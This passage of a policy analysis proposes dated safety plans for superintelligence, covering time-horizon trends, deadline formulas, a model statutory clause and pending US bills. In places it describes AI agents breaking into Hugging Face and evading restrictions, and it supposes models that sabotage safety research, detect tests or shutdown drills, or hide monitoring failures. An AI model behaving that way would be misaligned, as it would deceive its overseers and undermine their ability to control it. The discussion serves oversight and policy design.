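| **Preparations** | New company structures, contracts and reserves | Access to ordinary clean-up equipment | Changes that each factory chose |
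| **Main sanction** | Limits on growth, then forced sales | Loss of permission to operate | None for missing a reduction target |
| **Result** | Large changes, still untested at the biggest banks | Failed in the Deepwater Horizon disaster | About 30% larger cuts for some six years |

The oil law threatened companies with the loss of their right to operate, a harsher penalty than banks first faced. The threat had little effect because the regulator approved plans it should have rejected. Banks also filed plans with unrealistic assumptions until the two agencies acted together in 2016. JPMorgan then rethought its whole approach in less than six months. An AI law could give an agency the same power to reject a framework, but this would help only if the agency had staff who could recognise a bad one.

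The useful plans also led companies to prepare things they could not have improvised in time. JPMorgan moved money before it was in trouble, while BP had no cap ready for its well. Testing matters because it shows whether a company has made such preparations. An inspector could have learned more about BP's readiness from one realistic deep-water exercise than from hundreds of pages on wildlife and skimmers.

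A sanction also has to cost a company more than the preparation it is meant to prompt. Wells Fargo could not make certain acquisitions until it had fixed its plan, so delay became expensive for the bank. SB 53's fines are too small to make delay expensive for a large AI developer. Finally, Bennear's results suggest that planning can become less effective after a few years. Regulators would have to keep asking harder questions to prevent yearly plans from becoming a formality.

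### Where the comparison with superintelligence fails

The bank and oil laws both followed disasters that investigators could study. Lehman's collapse showed which contracts and subsidiaries caused trouble, and the Exxon Valdez spill showed how slowly clean-up equipment could arrive. Nobody has ever lost control of a superintelligent system, so planners have no similar disaster to study. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gives them some evidence about how AI agents get around restrictions, but people could still stop those agents. Planners who assumed that the same measures would stop a far more capable system would be making the kind of comparison that Clarke criticised.

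Regulators also have no agreed remedy for an inadequate superintelligence plan. When they rejected JPMorgan's plan, they could tell the bank to improve its estimates of cash and find buyers for its businesses. Officials who rejected a plan for superintelligence could not say with the same confidence what would make it acceptable, because no one has shown that any monitoring system works on a model much more intelligent than its monitors. They could still insist on preparations that would help in many scenarios, such as better protection of model weights and a rehearsed shutdown procedure, although these would be only a partial solution, as the banks' reserves were.

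Another difference is that a superintelligent model with aims of its own might study its developer's safeguards for weaknesses, which an oil spill cannot do. The model might also recognise a test, so a successful rehearsal would be weaker evidence of safety than a successful drill on an oil rig.

The most important difference may be that banks and oil companies survived their mistakes and improved their plans afterwards. The largest banks took more than seven years after the Dodd-Frank Act to submit a round of plans without serious deficiencies, and the oil industry prepared proper containment equipment only after the Deepwater Horizon spill. If people permanently lost control of a superintelligent system, they could not go back and correct the plan. Regulators would have to find and reject bad plans while AI systems were still weak enough for people to recover from a mistake.

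## When a superintelligence plan would fall due

Regulators can reject a bad plan early enough only if the law says when they must receive it. Current laws set dates for reviewing documents, but AI models now change a great deal between reviews. A law could instead set the deadline by estimating when a developer might have a dangerous model and subtracting the months needed to build and check the safeguards. The deadline depends heavily on what chance of the safeguards being late is considered acceptable, which is a reason not to let developers choose that figure.

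### Yearly reviews and a doubling time of 3.6 months

METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on a largely software-based set of tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow roughly threefold in six months and tenfold in a year.

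The table shows how much the horizon would grow between one legal deadline and the next if the trend continued.

| Legal deadline | Interval | Growth in task length | A 27-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of risk from in-house use (California and New York) | 3 months | 1.8 times | 48 hours |
| Model Report updates (the Code) | 6 months | 3.2 times | 86 hours |
| Framework reviews (California, New York and the Code) | 12 months | 10 times | 270 hours |
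| Disclosure statement (New York) | 24 months | 100 times | 2,700 hours |

A company could therefore review its framework when its models handle tasks that take a person three days, and not review it again until they handle tasks that take a person nearly seven weeks.

A yearly review seemed more adequate when California's legislature chose it. In a January update to its task set, METR (2026) put the doubling time at around seven months for the period from 2019 to 2025. At that pace, the horizon a little more than triples in a year. The yearly review that the law still requires now covers as much growth as 23 months did then.

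The Code partly makes up for this with deadlines that depend on events. It requires early reassessments when risks change. Samwald and colleagues also included lighter tests at "trigger points", which a signatory may define by computing power or stage of development as well as by time. If a company tests a model after every fixed amount of computing power used in training, faster training brings more frequent tests. But a signatory can skip the six-monthly Model Report update if it considers the model similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed, or if it will release a more capable model within a month.

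Information also reaches California's legislature slowly. From 1 January 2027, the state's act requires the Office of Emergency Services to report once a year on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. If the office reviews an incident just after one report, the legislature could wait almost 12 months to learn of it, unless the office forwards it sooner.

### Why task length is not a distance to superintelligence

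No one knows what time horizon, if any, would correspond to superintelligence. A January note from METR (2026), written by a researcher who helped create the time-horizon measure, corrects several common misreadings of it. A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half the tasks of that length, and some work needs a success rate of 98% or more, so a company cannot hand the model every task shorter than 27 hours. Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software. The failures that remain as horizons grow tend to be more complex and take people longer to fix, so doubling the horizon does not double the work a company can automate.

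The longest horizons in the table are especially hard to interpret. METR's tasks were self-contained when the researcher wrote the note, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. Equal proportional increases in the time horizon also aren't equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than from 30 minutes to five hours.

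Models are also weaker at work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of time horizons with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google.

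Progress could also speed up. If AI takes over AI research, today's trend will be a poor guide to what follows, though a sharp acceleration is not certain even then. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concludes from METR's study of Anthropic that full automation of AI research is much closer than he had thought, but he raises his estimate of a runaway acceleration only moderately. More capable AI systems would still need computing power for their experiments, and a shortage could slow them down.

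The doubling time is more useful for judging how quickly a framework goes out of date, and it seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blog analysis, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. If the doubling time is off by 10% either way, the horizon still grows about eightfold to thirteenfold between yearly reviews, which is a lot for one review to catch.

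### A date, a trigger or a forecast

The simplest rule would set one calendar date for every developer. Companies could not manipulate it, and a regulator would know when to have its reviewers ready. But the date would be a guess, and guesses about AI can go out of date within months. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029, meaning AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human team without AI. By 10 November, he and his colleagues all thought it likely in 2027, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). If a legislature had used the August forecast and required plans 15 months before the forecast date to allow time for preparation, they would have been due around October 2027, perhaps after the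 AI had arrived.

A law could instead make the plan due when a model reaches a stated capability. This ties the duty to real events, but the company starts planning when its safeguards should already be working. Legislators could avoid this delay by setting the trigger at a lower capability. Suppose the dangerous level is a horizon of about 500 hours, or three months of expert work, and the safeguards take 15 months. At the present pace the horizon grows 18-fold in 15 months, so the trigger would have to be about 28 hours, which public models have almost reached.

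An early trigger also gives less warning when progress speeds up. A trigger of about 113 hours would have given 15 months' notice of the same 500-hour level at the older doubling time of seven months, but it gives less than eight months' notice at a doubling time of 3.6 months.

The remaining option is to set the deadline by taking the developer's own forecast and subtracting its lead time, the time it needs to build, test and approve a safeguard. Different companies would then have different deadlines, based on the best information available about their models. The Code already makes signatories forecast when they will reach their next tier, so the AI Office would have a starting point. The weakness is that each company would supply the numbers that determine its own deadline.

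### Counting back from the forecast

The calculation itself is simple:

> Due date = *T(q)* − *B* − *R*

*T(q)* is the month by which the forecast gives a probability *q* that the company will have a model at the dangerous level. *B* is the number of months needed to build and test the safeguards, and *R* is the number needed for outside review.

Suppose a company's forecast gives a 10% chance of reaching the level by month 18 and a 50% chance by month 36. The company needs 12 months to build and test its safeguards, and the regulator needs three months to review them.

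| | *q* = 10% | *q* = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| **Forecast date, *T(q)*** | Month 18 | Month 36 |
| **Less 12 months to build and 3 to review** | 15 months | 15 months |
| **Plan due** | Month 3 | Month 21 |
| **Safeguards ready** | Month 18 | Month 36 |
| **Chance that the model arrives before the safeguards** | 10% | 50% |

As the last row shows, *q* is the probability that the safeguards will be late if the forecast is sound and the work starts on the due date and takes as long as expected. A company that plans around its 50% date, even if it calls that date its best estimate, is accepting even odds of having the model before the safeguards are ready.

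Delays raise the chance that safeguards will be late. If building took 16 months instead of 12, the safeguards in the 10% case would be ready in month 22. If the forecast's probability is spread evenly between months 18 and 36, the chance of being late would rise from 10% to about 19%. A four-month delay is plausible, since Anthropic postponed the first phase of its most experimental security research by four and a half months.

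In November, the AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. The fastest method gave a median of February 2027, and the slowest gave mid-2028. With the invented lead time of 15 months, the formula would have made plans due between November 2025, before SB 53 took effect, and spring 2027. These estimates are dates by which arrival is roughly 50% likely, so a rule based on a 10% chance would make plans due earlier.

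The forecasters published quickly, warned of possible errors and want a pause in frontier development. Naam's figures from OpenAI and Google are also a reason to expect slower progress. The estimates are for automated research, which would come before superintelligence, but the gap could be short. Lifland and colleagues cite a simple model of Davidson's in which superintelligence follows about a year later if software improvements alone can sustain the acceleration. In that case, a plan that needed 15 months would be about three months late if work on it began only when research was automated.

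### Who gains from choosing *q*

In the example, raising *q* from 10% to 50% gives the developer another 18 months before it has to present a design or pay a team to build it. The developer keeps most of that benefit, but much of the added risk falls on people outside the company, who could die in a disaster. Shareholders can lose only their investment. A developer that chose its own *q* would therefore have reason to choose a high one, even if its managers were sincere about safety.

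A very low *q* also has drawbacks. If the same forecast gave a 1% chance by month 9, a 1% rule would have made the plan due six months before the company did the calculation. The company could comply only by slowing its research or by relying on temporary protections until the safeguards were ready. It might also spend heavily on protection against a model that took another decade to arrive. A legislature or regulator is better placed than a company in a race to decide how much delay society should accept to reduce the danger, because that is a political question. Setting a single figure for all developers would also prevent a cautious company from facing an earlier deadline merely because it had chosen a lower *q* than its rivals.

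Even with *q* fixed, a company could delay its plan by adjusting the other numbers. If it moved its 10% date from month 18 to month 24, its plan would be due in month 9 instead of month 3. Claiming that it could build the safeguards in six months instead of 12 would also delay the plan by six months. The company could delay it by about 18 months if it forecast performance on its own messy projects instead of on benchmarks, because the 33-fold gap that Naam found at OpenAI equals about five doublings at METR's rate.

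A regulator could compare a company's forecast with what it told investors, and the time it says it needs to build safeguards with how long earlier ones took. The regulator would still struggle to prove that a forecast was dishonest. METR studied the pace of research at Anthropic and found that much of the evidence the company later withheld from publication had several plausible interpretations. Two honest experts could interpret such evidence differently and arrive at due dates a year apart.

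Honest forecasters also make wrong predictions. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes predicting on 14 January that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Within two months METR had estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, more than double the previous best, and she judged her forecast much too conservative. In November METR's figure for the best public models was 27 hours, close to her original guess, though METR had by then added harder tasks. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, underestimated progress. Less than three months before its November update, its most aggressive model implied a chance of under 4% that progress would be as fast as the group now thinks it is.

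A change in such forecasts could move a plan's due date into the past. If new evidence in month 3 moved the example company's 10% date from month 18 to month 12, the plan's due date would also move six months earlier and would already have passed. If the company recalculated the date only once a year, it might not discover this until the model had arrived.

### The argument for waiting

Many people who work on AI safety doubt that detailed plans for superintelligence are worth writing yet. Versions of this argument appear in both Amodei's essay and Anthropic's policy. In an interview with podcast host Rob Wiblin, Google DeepMind safety researcher Rohin Shah was unenthusiastic about companies making firm safety commitments under public or political pressure.

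The strongest version of this view includes an alternative to a long-range plan. A company forecasts capabilities and risks as far ahead as it usefully can, works out how to deal with them, and repeats this as new evidence comes in. The step from one model to the next is much smaller than from today's models to superintelligence, so each round of preparation can draw on tests of a fairly similar system. A plan for superintelligence written now would rest mostly on speculation, and staff might spend years on a danger that never appears and miss a real one.

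The uncertainty about dates strengthens this argument. According to METR's January note, an earlier version of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model is extremely sensitive to an assumption about how quickly time horizons will accelerate. Changing that assumption alone can move the predicted date of the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. Few people would want a company to draw up detailed engineering plans in 2026 for a system that might arrive 24 years later.

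Waiting may also make the work quicker. If AI models could do much of the engineering and cut the building time in the example from 12 months to six, the plan would be due in month 9 instead of month 3. A company that started too early would do by hand, and probably less well, work that its models could soon do.

This is a strong case against demanding detail now but a weaker one for setting a late deadline, because greater uncertainty usually brings the due date forward. Suppose two companies both give a 50% chance of reaching the dangerous level by month 36. One is fairly sure of its timing and gives a 10% chance by month 30, so under a 10% rule its plan is due in month 15. The other is much less sure and gives a 10% chance by month 18, so its plan is due in month 3, a year earlier, because it has less reason to rule out an early arrival.

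The step-by-step method also works only if each round of preparation finishes before the next model arrives. Cotra notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. At that pace, a safeguard that takes 12 months to build would span almost five releases, so the company would have to start work before seeing the first of those models to have the safeguard ready for the fifth.

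The point about help from AI is the hardest of these to answer. Models that build safeguards faster would probably also build their successors faster, so the forecast date could get closer as the building time shrinks. Human reviewers would still need their three months. And a company that used its models to build the system meant to monitor them would have to trust those models before that system existed.

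### An outline first and the details later

A law could account for the uncertainty by setting deadlines in stages. In the example with a 10% rule, the company would submit a short outline of its monitoring system in month 3, including what it did not yet know. By month 9, it would have tested the main unknowns on existing models and chosen a design. It would give the finished system to reviewers in month 15, and they would approve or reject it by month 18.

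The Moon landing is a precedent for committing to a deadline before knowing how to meet it. President Kennedy announced the deadline in May 1961, more than a year before NASA decided how its spacecraft would get there.

Each safeguard has its own lead time, so the formula suggests that the duty should be staged. The table uses month 18 as the 10% date for three invented examples.

| Safeguard | Time to build | Time to review | Plan due |
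|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres that can stop a foreign state from stealing a model | 24 months | 3 months | Nine months ago |
| A system that monitors models doing research | 12 months | 3 months | Month 3 |
| A limit on which research decisions staff may leave to models | 2 months | 3 months | Month 13 |

The argument for waiting is fairly convincing for the last of these, since the company would learn a lot about its models in the next 13 months. It is least convincing for the data centres. They take the longest to build, and the company can design them without knowing much about how a superintelligent model would think, because the thieves would be people or AI systems already in use.

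Sceptics can reply that a company would fill an early outline with vague phrases, which could reassure the public without changing anything, as symbolic plans did in other industries. Requiring the company to state unknowns would help only if it also had to say how it would resolve them. For example, it might write, "We do not know whether a weaker model can detect sabotage by a stronger one. By month 9 we will test this with pairs of our existing models. If the weaker model misses more than one attempt in ten, we will restrict the stronger model's access instead of relying on the weaker one to detect sabotage." The company could be wrong about all of this, but a reader could check in month 9 whether it had run the test.

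An early outline could also commit a company to a bad idea. Suppose a company plans to monitor its models mainly by reading their written reasoning. It hires a team, builds the software and persuades the regulator that the approach is sound. A year later, its new models no longer reason in a form that people can follow. Managers may not want to abandon work they have paid for, and officials may not want to admit that they approved the wrong approach. NASA could see whether a rocket flew, but a company may not find out that its monitoring has failed, because a capable model could hide the failure.

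Evidence could settle part of this disagreement. Those who would wait need to show that companies can build safeguards within the warning time they are likely to get. Records of how long past safeguards took to go from idea to working system would help, as would evidence that designs made for one generation of models were useless for the next. Those who want early outlines need to show that writing one leads a company to start work sooner, test its assumptions, or drop a bad idea while there is still time to replace it.

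Anthropic's roadmap is a small sample, and its evidence is mixed. The company finished its jailbreak project early, which shows that it could plan at least one safeguard well in advance. Its published doubts about isolated computer networks suggest that a public goal need not commit a company to a bad design. But both goals concerned threats that Anthropic could already study, so they don't show that a company can usefully outline a safeguard against a model far more capable than its own staff.

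## What such a plan would have to contain, and how it could become law

An early outline helps only if the law specifies what belongs in it. Current frameworks lack six things: named future levels of capability, safeguards and evidence for each level, a funded programme for the research still missing, a rule on what the developer must stop doing if that research is late, outside review with the power to reject, and practice exercises. OpenAI, Anthropic and members of Congress all proposed changes to the law in 2026, but none of their proposals, as published or reported, would require a company to write a dated plan for superintelligence. The most likely route to such a requirement is the main bill in Congress, which would let a federal official set minimum contents for frameworks. But the version introduced in July would also stop states from requiring such plans themselves.

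### The six additions

The EU Code lets a company define only the tier just above its best model. A planning law would set the tiers itself and require every company to cover both superintelligence and AI that does AI research unaided. Otherwise a company whose stated goal is superintelligence could keep filing documents that cover only small advances in capabilities such as hacking.

Fixed levels can miss dangerous models, because abilities do not develop in a neat order. A model might prove theorems that no mathematician could but fail to run a three-month project, and it would then fall short of superintelligence however dangerous it was. Companies can also dispute the test, as the disagreement over Anthropic's research threshold showed. The regulator should therefore choose the tests, and treat a level as reached unless the company can show that its model falls short. Even then, nobody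 has a complete test for the top level. Examiners may have no way to check a five-year strategy, although they can check a proof they could not have found themselves.

For each level, the plan would list the safeguards and the evidence that would show they work. The evidence matters more, because a company can promise "monitoring" without saying how well it must work. Suppose one model monitors another for sabotage and catches all 300 attempts that testers plant. By a standard statistical rule, the company can be 95% confident that the monitor misses fewer than about 1% of such attempts (3 divided by 300). To show a miss rate below one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 attempts without a miss. A company that had to write down its target miss rate would learn early how much testing it needed.

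The rule holds only for attempts like the planted ones. A company could get a good result by planting attempts that are easy to detect, and a model cleverer than the testers might find a method they had not thought of. Outside testers could design the attempts instead, but more people would then see the company's weak points.

Most companies would have to write that they know of no safeguard that would work for superintelligence. The law should accept that answer. It involves no guesswork, so it avoids the usual objection to early planning. But a company that gave this answer could not build or use a superintelligent model until it could name a safeguard that would work.

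A plan for superintelligence would need a research programme with a responsible person, a budget and milestones. OpenAI announced something close to this in July 2023, when it set up a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out within four years how to control superintelligence. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured. Both men left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling to get computing power. Although the commitment had named leaders, a deadline and a budget, OpenAI could drop it without legal penalty.

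A company could inflate its budget by counting its ordinary security staff, or by hiring forty researchers and giving them too little computing power. The plan should therefore state both staff and computing power, and an auditor should check both. Milestones can also distort research, because a scientist who must show a success by June will probably choose a question she can already answer. A better milestone is to have run a test by June, whatever the result.

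The company would also have to settle in advance what it will stop doing if it misses a milestone. A board that decides this after the miss, with a rival three weeks ahead, will usually find a reason to carry on. The stop can be narrow. If the monitor for research models is late, the company could keep selling its existing models but not let new ones run experiments unsupervised. It might evade a narrow rule, though, by moving the work to a subsidiary, or by retraining the model slightly and calling it a new one. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the main frontier AI bill before Congress, has useful wording for this, because its emergency orders bind affiliates and successors and normally extend to modified versions of a model. Any fine should be for hiding a missed milestone, because companies that were fined for missing one would set only milestones they were sure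 to meet.

An outside reviewer who can only comment will change little when the company disagrees. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found this weakness in a proposed federal scheme. CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block the release, and developers could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement's strength would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing. A law could instead make developers wait for an answer, but an understaffed office would then hold up the whole industry.

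Private reviewers could do some of the reviews if they were independent. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the government has to do them at first because no independent market for them exists yet. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that a government team might be faster as well as more independent, since there are only about five leading laboratories to cover.

Exercises would test whether the plan works. One night, without warning, an observer could order the company to stop every AI agent doing research. The observer would record how long this took, how many agents kept running, and whether the staff could continue the work without them. The exercise would waste expensive computing time. The company might also find out the date, and a capable model might detect the drill and comply. Even so, the result would be better evidence that the company can stop its agents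 than a written assurance.

### A sample clause

The following invented clause combines the six additions:

> (a) By a date the office sets, a large frontier developer shall file a plan for each of these levels that its models have not reached: (1) a model that can carry out AI research without human help; (2) a model that exceeds the best human experts in nearly all intellectual work.
>
> (b) For each level, the plan shall state the date by which the developer estimates a 10% chance of reaching it; the safeguards that must work by then; the test results that would show they work; and the research still needed, with a responsible person, a budget, a share of computing power and dated milestones. A developer that knows of no adequate safeguard shall say so.
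>
> (c) The plan shall list the activities the developer will suspend if it misses a milestone. The developer shall report a missed milestone within 14 days and suspend those activities.
>
> (d) Until the office has approved the safeguards for a level, a developer shall not train or use a model that it has reason to expect will reach that level.
>
> (e) Twice a year, on dates the office does not announce, the developer shall shut down all its research models in front of outside observers.

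Paragraphs (a) and (b) would satisfy the first four questions of the planning test, but a company could comply with both and still continue development. Only paragraph (d) would hold the company back. The phrase "reason to expect" weakens that paragraph, because training sometimes produces abilities that nobody predicted. A stricter draft would also require approval for any training run above a certain size.

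In California, the legislature would do better to add the clause as a separate sentence after SB 53's list, beginning "The framework shall also state", than as an eleventh item in the list. The list requires a developer to describe only how it "approaches" each subject. The legislature would also have to give an agency the power to approve safeguards, which no agency has under SB 53.

New York's new office could probably adopt paragraphs (a) and (b) and the reporting duty in (c) by rule. The suspensions, approvals and drills would need legislation.

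The EU would need to add the least text, since the Code already requires developers to make a forecast, outline safeguards and not proceed when risks are unacceptable. The AI Office could issue guidance that tiers for loss of control are "appropriate" only if they extend to unaided AI research and to superintelligence. A revision of Measure 1.1 could then require a forecast for every tier and a completion date for every safeguard.

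In a July 2025 statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who chaired the drafting of the Code suggested reviewing it about every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases and continuous guidance from the AI Office in between. On that schedule, the first review would fall in mid-2027. Models now change so much in two years that the AI Office would have to rely heavily on guidance to keep the Code current.

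The AI Office would also need people to write the guidance and judge the plans. The chairs supported a proposal to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff. They recommended the hiring methods of Britain's AI Security Institute, which has its own headhunters and pays technical experts unusually well for a government body. The foresight unit they proposed would be well suited to handle the tests that define each level, because its staff would follow frontier research full-time. These changes would not oblige a company to sign a tougher Code, and Meta refused to sign the first one.

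### How the current proposals compare

OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed. In August 2025 it asked Governor Newsom to let federal and international frameworks count towards compliance with state law (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). A year later, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, the company asked California to strengthen the act.

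*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants developers to be required to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defines these as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That definition would not cover a model that sabotaged its own developer's safety research, though OpenAI also asked for stronger protection against models that circumvent internal controls. The change would apply SB 53's duties earlier in a model's life, but it would not make a company prepare for a model it had yet to start training.

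Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the more ambitious FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill copies California's definition of catastrophic risk with small changes and keeps the words "single incident", so the definition would miss the same gradual loss of control. But the bill would make developers report any loss of control within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. Developers could be fined up to $1 million for each day of a violation, or up to $365 million for a violation that lasted a year.

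The bill lists nine subjects for a framework, and only one clearly concerns the future. Under that one, a developer would have to explain how it uses a third party to "assess the risk that such risk thresholds will be exceeded". This is hard to do without thinking about future models, but the developer would not have to give a date or name a safeguard.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would also set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. The rules must "at a minimum" address the nine subjects, which suggests that the Under Secretary could add a tenth, such as the one covered in the first two paragraphs of the sample clause. A developer could reply that Congress meant the Under Secretary only to fill in the details of the nine. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) would support that argument, because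 it describes the rulemaking authority as "narrow".

The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier, who would report at least every six months on whether their safeguards were adequate. The developer would have to answer each report with the corrections it had made "or intends to take", which would require a little planning to fix faults in existing safeguards. A verifier could not reject a framework, but if it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could order a suspension of the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding.

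The bill treats safeguards as adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is a weak standard for superintelligence. Read literally, it would allow a model with a 1% chance of killing 50 million people, or 500,000 expected deaths, if the model was likely to save a million lives. A developer that expected superintelligence to cure most diseases could use this standard to justify a very large risk.

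Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, gives the government less power. Under its main test, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) notes that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and that evaluators could certify themselves. He quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who predicts that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

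Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, containment failures and the risks of automated AI research. The draft therefore deals with at least one of the two levels a plan should cover. But he objects that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe, so only Congress could add a planning duty later. Anthropic has said it will revise the wording that overrides state laws.

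| | OpenAI's request | FRONTIER Act, July text | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Future capability** | None | None by name | Provisions on automated AI research |
| **Outside review** | Not part of the request | Licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Evaluators who certify themselves |
| **Who could stop a model** | Not part of the request | The Secretary of Commerce, if the risk is imminent | A federal court, if the risk is imminent |
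| **State frontier AI laws** | Strengthens California's | Overrides them | Overrides them |

A fourth proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, covers a single safeguard. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), it would require developers of the most advanced systems to maintain the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. Developers would therefore have to prepare for an emergency that has not happened, and the shutdown drill in the sample clause would show whether they were doing so.

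### Federal preemption

Federal law can override state law, so Congress could cancel a planning rule in California or New York. A president cannot do this by executive order alone. President Trump's order of 11 December 2025 created a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and withheld some federal broadband money from states with AI laws the administration considers onerous. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that a year of efforts to override state AI laws had produced no statute by late November 2026. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to do this.

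Colorado's experience suggests that pressure can get a state AI law weakened without a court ruling. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over the state's AI Act. In May 2026, before any judge had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a law based mainly on notices. EPIC said the new law removed many of the important safety and testing requirements.

Congress is the greater threat to a state planning rule. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state laws for three years. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called their plan the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so much state law.

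The July text of the FRONTIER Act has no time limit but covers only three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. It would stop states from requiring developers to disclose a plan or get outside approval for their safeguards. A simple ban on using research models without a working monitor falls under none of the three subjects, so it might survive. A state could then forbid the activity but not require the company to report on it, an odd result that a court might resist.

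In November, Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that are more protective than the federal one. She will be in the majority when Democrats take over the House in January. A state rule with dates and approvals would probably count as more protective, though a developer could argue that publishing its timetable made its models easier to steal. Putting the planning duty in the federal minimum requirements would avoid the problem.

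### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California considered a state law that made large social media platforms report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The court held that this requirement was probably unconstitutional because it made companies express views on controversial subjects. California later agreed not to enforce that part of the law.

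Courts are more lenient when a business has to disclose plain facts about what it sells, such as the number of people building a monitoring system. But a date for superintelligence is an opinion on which experts disagree, and a developer could argue that by requiring one, the state was making it endorse a theory of AI risk. Letting developers file their plans confidentially might not solve this problem. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, also from 2024, the same court blocked a duty to assess whether online services might expose children to harmful content, even though the assessments would have gone to the attorney general rather than the public.

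That decision also helps the state. The judges objected to making the companies assess the dangers of speech, but suggested that a duty to report other risks from a service might be acceptable. Theft of a model, sabotage and loss of control are mostly risks that don't involve speech. Securities law also offers some support, since it has long required listed companies to discuss known trends and uncertainties that could affect their business.

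Later AI cases give limited guidance. In 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law on deceptive AI-made election material, but that law regulated political speech directly. xAI's challenge to a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data is more relevant. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend that law while the case continued. But the summaries describe data that developers have already used, so even a final victory for the state would not settle whether it may require forecasts.

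A legislature could reduce the risk by making paragraph (d) of the sample clause the main rule and treating the plan as evidence that the company is ready. The oil-spill law works in much the same way. The state would then mainly be regulating what the company does, and courts let states require more paperwork in support of such rules. But this would be an approval law, which developers would fight much harder than a disclosure law.

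### Security and trade secrets

Publishing a complete plan would reveal to rivals and foreign spies which abilities a company expected and when, and where its defences were weakest. The company could therefore file the full version with the regulator and publish a shorter one. The public version might give each level, a date to the nearest half-year, the milestones met and missed, and the activities the company would suspend. Anthropic already publishes target dates for its safeguards, so the need for secrecy does not rule out a public version.

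The full versions would make the regulator's office an attractive target, because a thief could find the weak points of every leading laboratory in one place. Reviewers could instead read the most sensitive parts on the company's premises. The FRONTIER Act lets developers insist on this for compliance audits and restrict note-taking and copying.

If the leading company published even a rough date, such as expecting automated research by mid-2027, its rivals might hurry. They already hear such dates, though, since OpenAI has publicised its own. Unlike a publicity target, the forecast in a plan would include the safeguards that have to be ready first.

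### Those who want more, and those who want less

Some people think no plan would be enough. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and that governments should agree internationally to halt work on it. Someone who accepts this could see a planning law as harmful, because it would make a reckless project look responsible and let politicians feel they had acted.

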